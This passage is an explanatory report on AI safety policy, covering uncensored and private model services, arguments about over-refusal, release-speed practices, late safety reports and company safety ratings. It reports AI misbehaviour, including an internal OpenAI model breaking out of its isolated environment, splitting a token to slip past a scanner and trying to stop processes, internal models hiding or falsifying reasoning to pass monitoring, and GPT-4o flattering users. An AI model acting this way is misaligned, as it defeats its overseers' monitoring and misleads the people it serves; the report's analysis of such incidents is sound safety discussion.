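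A user's request goes over an encrypted connection to Venice's proxy, a server that passes it on to the chosen model. Venice says it doesn't store the request or the answer, and that it keeps the conversation on the user's own device. The handling of the request after the proxy depends on the model, and Venice's *Privacy* page describes four modes.

| Mode | What happens to the request | Where it is readable after it leaves the user's device |
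|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice forwards it without the user's identity | At Venice in passing, and at the model's provider |
| Private | It goes to machines whose operator has agreed by contract to keep nothing | At Venice in passing, and on the machine that runs the model |
| Trusted execution environment | The model runs in a part of the hardware sealed off from the machine's operator | At Venice in passing, and inside the sealed hardware |
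| End-to-end encrypted | The user's device encrypts it and only the sealed hardware can decrypt it | Only inside the sealed hardware |

The last mode gives strong protection but disables web search and memory because both need readable text. In the anonymous mode, Venice hides the user's account, but the provider still sees everything the user writes, so a person who types their name and diagnosis has identified themselves.

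Venice keeps some information about its users, which may include an account or wallet identifier, an IP address (which can help to identify a user), the time of each request and the model used. A court that ordered Venice to hand over its records might learn when someone used a certain model, but not what they asked.

Some limits on content also remain. Venice promises "no content filtering" in *Restructure docs* (Aquino, 2026), a revision of its documentation, but it told SiliconANGLE that it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. It also can't remove other companies' safeguards. Venice offers access to Anthropic's Claude, according to the same documentation, and customers who use Claude this way still get the refusals that Anthropic trained into it. Venice can choose versions that seldom refuse only when it uses open-weight models.

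Nous Research announced its Hermes 4 models as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". A neutrally aligned model should follow the outlook given in its system prompt, the standing instructions that someone writes before a conversation starts. If the instructions describe a cynical detective, the model should stay cynical and not break off to moralise. In its report on Hermes 3, Nous promised a model with no "latent thoughtcrime", its term for ideas that a model has been trained to avoid.

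To measure its progress, Nous created RefusalBench, a test of how willing models are to help with requests that other models commonly refuse. Nous reports in its description of Hermes 4 that the model scored higher than any of the popular models it was compared with. Readers should interpret the score carefully, because a model can raise it by helping criminals as well as people with legitimate requests, such as crime novelists.

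Calling Hermes "neutral" is also an overstatement. Much of its knowledge comes from training by Meta or Alibaba, and Nous chose the examples that changed its behaviour. Nous says its models are "aligned to you", but the owner of an app built on Hermes usually writes the system prompt, and the person using the app may not know what it contains.

### Free expression and distrust of companies

Voorhees explained his reasons in an essay when he launched Venice. Axios reported that he compared separating the state from AI to separating church and state. The idea is that people increasingly use AI to think, so a government that controls AI's answers gains some control over their thoughts. Voorhees now says Venice's mission is to protect intelligence from "mass surveillance and censorship".

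Teana Baker-Taylor of Venice applied the argument to companies as well. In *The Future of AI* (Baker-Taylor, 2024), a talk at a conference for Ethereum developers, she warned that a few companies could become "the arbiter of truth" and argued that no entity, private or public, should have that power.

A company's refusal is milder than a government ban. A novelist whose chatbot won't write a torture scene can write it herself or try another chatbot, and the company is free to decide what it will produce. But this argument depends on there being other chatbots to try. If three companies serve nearly everyone and all refuse the same subjects, the novelist has little choice, and a government that wants to suppress a subject only has to persuade three companies.

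Distrust of companies is a better argument for open weights than for Venice. Venice is itself a company that decides which models to offer and which illegal activities to block, and its users have to trust those decisions. Unless they use the encrypted mode, they also have to trust its promise not to store their prompts. Someone who runs Hermes on their own computer doesn't need to trust Venice.

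### User responsibility and people who did not consent

Nous wants models to follow the user's values, which leaves the user responsible for the consequences. Most people accept this for ordinary tools. A shop sells kitchen knives without asking what they are for, and the law punishes the few customers who stab someone. On this view, developers who train models to refuse requests treat millions of honest adults as suspects because of a few criminals.

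The argument works well when the user bears the risk, but badly when the harm falls on someone else. An adult who wants frank information about a drug they intend to take can decide whether the risk is worth it. A woman whose former partner uses a model to make sexual images of her has not consented, and many refusals exist to protect people in her position.

Defenders can reply that the law already protects these people and that punishing the offender is fairer than restricting everyone. But the police have to find the offender first, and a service that stores no prompts gives them less evidence. Venice's promise of privacy therefore weakens the argument from responsibility. Investigators may still find conversations on a suspect's device, and societies accept a similar loss of evidence from encrypted messaging. Unlike an AI model, though, a messaging service doesn't write the malware. Punishment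 also comes only after the victim has been harmed.

### Private thought

People now ask chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and failing marriages. Venice's Proudman told SiliconANGLE that one breach, one disgruntled employee or one subpoena could expose all of these conversations. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, also describes stored prompts as durable records of private thought and says that someone will inevitably subpoena or sell them. Venice keeps no central store of conversations, so that there is nothing to steal or hand over.

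This is a good reason not to keep prompts, but it doesn't require a model without safeguards. The tendency to refuse is trained into a model's weights, so it works just as well on a laptop or in sealed hardware, where no company can read the conversation. A filter could run on the same device and block an answer without reporting it to anyone. A service could therefore offer Venice's strongest privacy mode with a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent.

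Privacy rules out some safeguards. A provider that cannot read requests cannot notice that a customer has tried forty versions of the same forbidden question and close the account, so a determined user can keep trying until the model answers. Defenders of private services accept this risk because catching such a user would mean monitoring everyone else's conversations too. As a compromise, a provider could monitor only the few models with dangerous abilities, though customers of those models would lose their privacy.

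### Harm from wrongful refusals

Safety tests usually count harmful answers, but refusals can also do harm. When the safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's logs, they delayed the people trying to stop an attack. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* blames "excessive guardrails" and notes that an open model handled the logs. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces this claim to one developer's account.

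These cases show that some safeguards are poorly targeted, not that models should have none. The model that helped Hugging Face was Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not a copy with its refusals removed. Developers could train models to refuse less often in security work while still refusing to plan a poisoning. Defenders of unrestricted models doubt that companies will find the right balance. Companies have a reason to make their models refuse too much, because the public blames them when a model helps a criminal but hardly anyone hears about a nurse who got no answer about an overdose. Competition corrects this to some extent, since annoyed customers can leave.

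### Do safety claims protect incumbents?

Some sceptics think the leading companies exaggerate the danger because restrictions would benefit them. Sacks wrote in July that the closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. In September he told technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

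The title of Constantin's article comes from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. The day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, he called the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that he also plays down the risk of an apocalypse. He complains that his rivals let their agents escape and then talked about dangers to humanity when they should have admitted to poor engineering.

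When Mensch accuses particular companies of negligence, he assumes that careless handling of agents is dangerous. He says that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. These are reasons for better testing and containment, including at Mistral, but not for thinking that the worst risks are imaginary.

The companies' conduct gives the charge of self-interest some support. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for tighter controls. When the open-weights letter appeared, Constantin observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, had not signed it. OpenAI and Google signed within days (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), which leaves Anthropic as the clearest opponent. Signing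 a letter is easy, but OpenAI had also published the weights of gpt-oss and delayed its own product by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that only wanted to hurt its rivals would not have done either.

The critics have commercial interests too. Axios notes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, and Lambert adds that Nvidia doesn't want to depend on a few large customers who might design their own chips. Mensch warns businesses that closed providers keep their data and compete with them, and Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that this warning is also a sales pitch. A slowdown across all developers would also make it harder for Mistral to catch up. Since nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell, their motives are a poor guide to who is right. Russell and Bengio have warned of the same dangers, and neither runs a company that sells closed models.

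Even sincere proposals can burden small developers more than large ones, so the design of the rules matters as well as the motive. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, in which developers may publish the weights of most models but must first show that the risks of the most capable ones are manageable. The signatories of the letter prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", though they acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. Özcan and colleagues object that by the time a harm has been demonstrated, the weights will be on thousands of computers. The signatories reply that early restrictions would weaken competition and drive innovation abroad. An American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2, which either Hugging Face or an attacker could use.

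## The case for releasing at market speed and correcting later

The companies that signed the open-weights letter want governments to respond only to demonstrated harms. Some developers apply a similar idea to their own products. They test a new model briefly, release it when there is demand for it, and correct faults as users find them, though few would describe their policy so bluntly. OpenAI has given the fullest defence of early release. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a series of steadily stronger models and use the experience with each one to make the next safer.

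### The reasons for releasing early

When OpenAI first let outside developers use its GPT-3 model in June 2020, it prepared mainly for misleading political content. It limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long texts by hand. A trial then showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, but some were advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies, uses that its first risk assessments had hardly considered. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) concludes that research alone would have taught the company far less.

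Real use can also reveal faults that are too rare for a test to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of producing that answer. A service with 100 million conversations a day will produce about a hundred such answers daily, and some of the users who receive them will complain.

Another argument is that small updates need less testing. A company that changes a chatbot's tone every few weeks can't repeat months of expert red-teaming each time, and would probably learn little if it did. Delay also keeps users from a better model, but they still have the old one while they wait, so a month's delay means they miss only a month of the improvement.

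Finally, a cautious company that falls behind may lose its influence over the industry. Anthropic made this argument when it weakened its pause pledge, but every competitor can make it at the same time.

OpenAI also found that safety work could please customers. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, which was GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, to the original model. But the company acknowledged that users' interests can differ from society's, since automated copywriting may help the people who sell the copy but make the internet worse. Customers will press a company to fix faults that annoy them, but they have less reason to complain about faults that hurt other people.

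These are reasons to learn from users, but they don't require a rushed launch. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both began as private trials. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", but also that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release and that later models might need longer.

### What OpenAI claims now

In early March 2025, OpenAI generalized from this experience in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can prepare for it only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. By 2025, the company expected gradual progress, in which developers learn from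 each model how to handle the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was the first-named author of the 2022 account, so he was not against learning from real use, but he objected to a change in who bears the burden of proof. The original wording gives him some support. As quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it described the caution of the GPT-2 period as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI has since softened this to "outsized".

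The theory also depends on progress being gradual. If a new model suddenly gains a dangerous ability, experience with its harmless predecessor won't help much. OpenAI partly accepts this, since the post describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

A month later, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped requiring tests before release of whether a model could help spread disinformation or influence elections. It would instead try to detect such misuse after release. CyberScoop reported that the company would rely on its research into influence campaigns and on stricter licensing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had also dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped the commitment.

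OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but its best recent evidence comes from a very limited release. In July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when its staff used a model built for long tasks. They told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The task instructions called for a submission to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and posted the results to GitHub. Another time, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later to avoid detection.

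The existing tests missed this behaviour because earlier models had stopped when they met such barriers. During the pause in access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the missed incidents to be low severity, although in one of them the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop and failed only because the command timed out.

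This is good evidence that tests alone are not enough. But the users were employees whom OpenAI was monitoring, and the company could withdraw the model at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now requires a safety review before each stage of release and examines alerts from internal use before the public gets a model. According to the article, OpenAI admits that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. OpenAI's current policy is therefore closer to testing first than its 2025 theory was.

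### Missing and late system cards

A company in a hurry often finishes the model before the safety report. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House they would publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the best existing models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group that included Elon Musk's company xAI promised to be open about risk assessments.

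*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool. *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (TechCrunch, 2025) covered GPT-4.1, and *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covered Grok 4. The table adds two OpenAI releases from 2026.

| Model | Released | Safety report | What was missing | Company's explanation |
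|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks after release | A system card at launch | None reported |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Still missing on 9 April 2025 | The model card | Tests took place before release and a report was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card planned; some results on 14 May 2025 | A system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
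| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Still missing on 17 July 2025 | The system card and all safety results | No reply to Fortune; an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026, for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | Separate results for Pro | For earlier Pro versions, that they used the same underlying model |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Early September 2026 | No missing report | None needed |

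For Gemini and Grok, the third column gives the dates of the articles, so the companies may have published reports later. A report published on time can also contain little information. Critics complained, for example, that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

OpenAI's most recent releases have a better record. The company published results for GPT-6 Astra, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026 OpenAI also rated the risks of its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and placed both at the Critical level for hacking.

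Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies that can't keep such basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly". A late report is weaker evidence of this than he suggests, because the company may have tested thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. But people who use the model before the report comes out can't tell whether it did.

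### Whether the explanations are sound

OpenAI defended its decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 by arguing that the model added little danger. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, an existing OpenAI model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). This is a sound reason to skip the most expensive tests for weapons and hacking if OpenAI has tested o3 properly. Outsiders can partly check Heidecke's comparison by running both models on public benchmarks.

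However, a less capable model can have weaker safeguards. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 against jailbreak prompts written by people. Both scores could have helped customers who had been building products on the model since April. OpenAI began publishing such results on a new website in May, which was a reasonable answer to its critics.

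Google could not have used the same excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model and the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

A developer may also justify an incomplete report by calling the release experimental. This is reasonable if a few hundred people have access, they know the model is unfinished, and the developer can withdraw access when something goes wrong. The justification no longer holds once anyone can use the model, because calling it experimental does not protect them. Outsiders can easily check who has access, how the company advertises the model, and whether businesses are paying for it.

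When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the ordinary model's safety results as good evidence about the Pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. A Pro version appears to be the ordinary model with extra computation, which lets it work on several attempts in parallel. Relying on the ordinary model's results makes sense for refusals, which come from the same weights, but less sense for dangerous abilities, because a model may solve more hard problems when it gets several attempts at each. OpenAI recognised this and tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology because the ordinary model was already close to the High threshold.

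GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability, so separate hacking results for GPT-5.4 Pro would have been useful even if the same filters protected both versions. Outsiders can pay to test the Pro version, but a single biology benchmark run on its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, cost about $6,000.

Outsiders can do least when a company says it tested a model but publishes no results. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, wrote that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, which competes with xAI, called the failure to publish a report "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had run the tests properly, which nobody outside the company could check.

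Under the promises made in Seoul, developers may withhold sensitive details, but they should give those details to their home governments and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro. A yes would have revealed no dangerous information, and the testers could have confirmed that answer.

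OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check more of its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on its premises. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. Even restricted access lets someone outside the company confirm that a test took place.

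### Shorter tests and worried staff

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that calling them reduced was not very fair. Time is an imperfect measure of rigor, because an automated test that once took a week may now take an hour. But experts still need time to learn how a new model behaves, and laboratory studies with human volunteers take more than a few days. Outside evaluators made the same complaint to Axios in 2026, saying they now get days where they once got weeks.

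In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some employees thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers who knew the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

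The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to pass monitoring.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

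Anonymous sources can't show how many employees share these fears, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Both companies had also kept the models from the public, as a cautious developer should. Still, the account matters because people can't later correct faults they haven't noticed, and the employees doubted that they could always notice them.

Some of the pressure comes from investors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about doom, though another found the company's warnings credible.

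### What the GPT-4o rollback shows about correcting later

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a good test of the argument, because the company corrected a serious fault within days and explained in detail how it had missed the problem. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked useful. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, so this probably weakened the training that had limited flattery.

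The update passed its automated tests, none of which measured flattery. OpenAI also gave it to a small group of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and the users' feedback and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

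Supporters of early release consider this a success. Public use exposed a fault the tests had missed, and OpenAI removed it for everyone in less than a week. The company also promised to add tests for flattery and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

However, the case weakens two other arguments for releasing at market speed. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Real use also didn't reveal the fault at first. Users in the trial approved of a model that was bad for some of them, and users' approval had helped to cause the problem. A company that monitors only customer satisfaction can make such a fault worse. Expert testers had noticed something before the launch, so stricter release requirements might have prevented the harm.

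The correction was quick because the fault was easy to see and OpenAI ran every copy of the model. xAI was in a similar position in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new ones. Most of the harm from such faults is also limited, because users can usually ignore a silly or flattering answer. But Monday's rollback would not have helped someone who had stopped taking medicine on GPT-4o's advice that weekend.

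Real use works well for discovering common faults with small consequences, but it is a very bad way to discover a fault that could kill thousands of people the first time it appears. If a model helps one user in a hundred million to make a biological weapon, the developer may learn about it only from the attack. Millions of satisfied users beforehand would not have shown that the model was safe, because hardly any of them would have tried to make a weapon. Developers need to test specifically for such dangerous abilities before anyone outside has access.

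Correction also fails for released weights, because a developer can't recall them. Users may not want the corrected version, since those in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering one. OpenAI defends iterative deployment but makes an exception for sharing the weights of increasingly capable models, saying that a developer should first consider how a malicious user could modify them.

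## How far do developers' safety practices differ?

Releasing a model early and correcting it later can work only if the company looks for faults, and companies may differ a great deal in how hard they look. Outsiders can't watch a developer test its models, so they have to compare developers by reading what the companies publish, sending them questions, and testing released models themselves.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which covers nine companies. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, but seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, assigned the grades.

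### How the index works

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Six indicators cover risk assessment, meaning the tests a company ran on its current flagship model and outsiders' role in them. Nine cover current harms, including benchmark results, known incidents and military use. Safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's plans for controlling AI that equals or surpasses people) and governance (its legal structure and whistleblower protections) have four each. Ten cover information sharing, including lobbying on AI laws.

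Most of the evidence came from system cards, research papers, news reports and benchmarks. The institute also sent every company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, though xAI had answered earlier questionnaires.

Reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew well, using an absolute standard. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive tests with independent review, and an F means there was no credible assessment. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains, weighting them equally. In the resulting score, an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

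| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
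| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, although one passage of the institute's report gives it a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. The drops of 0.69 points from Google DeepMind to Meta and 0.44 points from Meta to Z.ai are more informative. Below the second drop, five companies are within 0.55 points of one another.

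A company's rank is also a poor guide to any single safety practice. Meta had outside testers finish testing Muse Spark before most of its staff could use the model. OpenAI, which ranks two places higher, let its staff use GPT-5.5 widely before outside testing was complete.

### Anthropic and xAI

The index ranked Anthropic first and xAI third from last, although both are American companies with published safety frameworks. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with xAI's Grok 4.1.

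Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by having eleven experts red-team it and by giving it long virology tasks. The company also checked whether the model could get around the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. It tested the model's hacking on about 1,500 known software flaws, and examined whether the model could speed up AI research or hide its own misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to the model before release and simulated an attack on a company's network.

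xAI's tests were narrower. It gave Grok 4.1 questions on biology and chemistry, two hacking benchmarks, and tests of honesty and flattery, which suggested that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than before. The model card has no results on AI research, assigns no level of risk and mentions no outside testers. xAI did test the model with its safeguards removed, as careful developers do. It had released Grok 4 without any safety results, so its disclosure had improved.

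Anthropic and xAI differ less on the most demanding kinds of evidence. Neither ran an uplift trial on the model in question, though Anthropic had run them on the earlier Opus 4.6. Neither had independent experts check whether its own tests were sound. The institute found no report of either practice for the other seven companies' flagship models. Since both companies judge their own tests, the gap between Anthropic's C+ and xAI's D- reflects Anthropic's wider testing.

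xAI's F for current harms reflects damage already done. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce sexual abuse images of children and to make fake nude pictures of real people, including minors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, describes an earlier incident in July 2025. After an update relaxed its filters, Grok produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped the chatbot's text replies.

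Anthropic got a B- in the same domain for good benchmark results and for refusing to let its models be used for domestic surveillance. But reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. A reviewer who gave most weight to that report could reasonably have graded Anthropic much lower.

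Anthropic's safety framework also got a B-. It defines risk levels in detail, makes a named officer responsible and provides for outside reviews, but reviewers objected to the weaker pause pledge. xAI's framework contains some useful thresholds, but it got a D because it doesn't specify who must act when a model crosses one. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The widest gap, between a B and an F, is in governance, where there is the least evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index that have published a whistleblower policy. The institute acknowledges that its grades for the lower-ranked companies depended largely on an absence of evidence. A missing policy is a fault, since an employee who sees an alarming test result needs to know whom to tell, but it doesn't show that anyone at xAI has suppressed a warning.

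Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing because it publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. No other company in the index does both. xAI, which got a D, has published some of its instructions.

The gap is smallest in existential safety, where Anthropic got a D+ and xAI an F. Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies, and gave them higher marks mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

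### What open-weight developers document

Casper and colleagues used a simpler method to compare open-weight developers. In October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They then searched the documentation of each organisation's most popular 2025 model family for safeguards suited to open weights.

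Six of the ten developers mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data. IBM devoted a section to it, while OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote no more than three sentences. DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai and the research group GSAI-ML didn't mention it. Only OpenAI reported testing modified versions of a model, gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or marking it so that people could trace copies.

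Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these techniques, may be using them without writing about them, or may be waiting for methods that work, and they don't intend their survey as a scorecard. The right explanation probably varies by technique. A company can filter its data without anyone noticing, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A staged release is hard to miss, and if none is reported, there probably wasn't one.

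A safeguard that a developer mentions may still be weak. Some of the six developers described filtering only in later stages of training, when a model has already acquired most of its knowledge. OpenAI wrote more about gpt-oss than most developers did about their models, but a study of worst-case misuse found that one way of filtering its data was ineffective. The survey also excludes the separate filter programs that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia offer with their models, because users can choose not to run them.

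The survey is now a year old, and practice has changed a little. The makers of Apertus 1.5 tested copies of the model with the refusals removed, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it did further tests. Companies can use the same test for different purposes. CyberGym, for example, measures how well a model finds flaws in real software. Z.ai reported the earlier GLM-5's score of 43.2 per cent as a sign of the model's skill, whereas Anthropic ran the test on Opus 4.7 to find out how dangerous the model was.

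### Transparency scores and shared benchmarks

Stanford HAI reports the results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models' training, abilities, risks and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14.

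Eight of these companies are also in the Safety Index, which ranks them in roughly the same order. The main exception is DeepSeek, which ranks seventh of the eight for safety and fourth for transparency. Both comparisons depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so their agreement is weaker support for the Safety Index than it seems.

Transparency can't substitute for safety testing, because a company can fully describe its data, computing power and customers without having examined what a criminal could do with its model. IBM scored 95 on transparency for Granite 3.3, one of the ten model families surveyed by Casper and colleagues, who found no mention of tests on modified versions. OpenAI scored only 35, for its o3 model, but was the one developer that reported such tests for an open-weight release.

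Outsiders can compare models without relying on developers' disclosures by running the same test on each one, but the leading models now get similar scores on the available tests. On HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks covering bias, self-harm, harassment and similar problems, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. Either the models are almost equally safe in ordinary use, or the questions have become too easy.

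On the AILuminate benchmark, most models did well under normal conditions, but nearly every score fell when testers tried to get around the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. These results do little to help customers choose between companies, because the benchmark is still a trial version and the models are identified only by number.

Companies publish few results on shared safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI looked for reported results from seven leading models on nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Nearly all the developers report scores on the standard tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, though. According to Stanford HAI, the companies do run safety tests internally, but seldom in a form that outsiders can compare.

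### How good the grades are

The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume companies are truthful. Three of the four companies that ignored the questionnaire got an F overall.

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are especially loosely connected to safety: whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company could reject that ban and still test its models well. But information sharing doesn't explain the gap between the top and bottom companies. Anthropic's average letter grade across the other five domains is still about two points higher than xAI's.

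Questionnaire answers can also make developers' practices look better than they are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks. Evaluators' complaints of getting only days could still be accurate, because the institute asked about the longest period, not the usual one.

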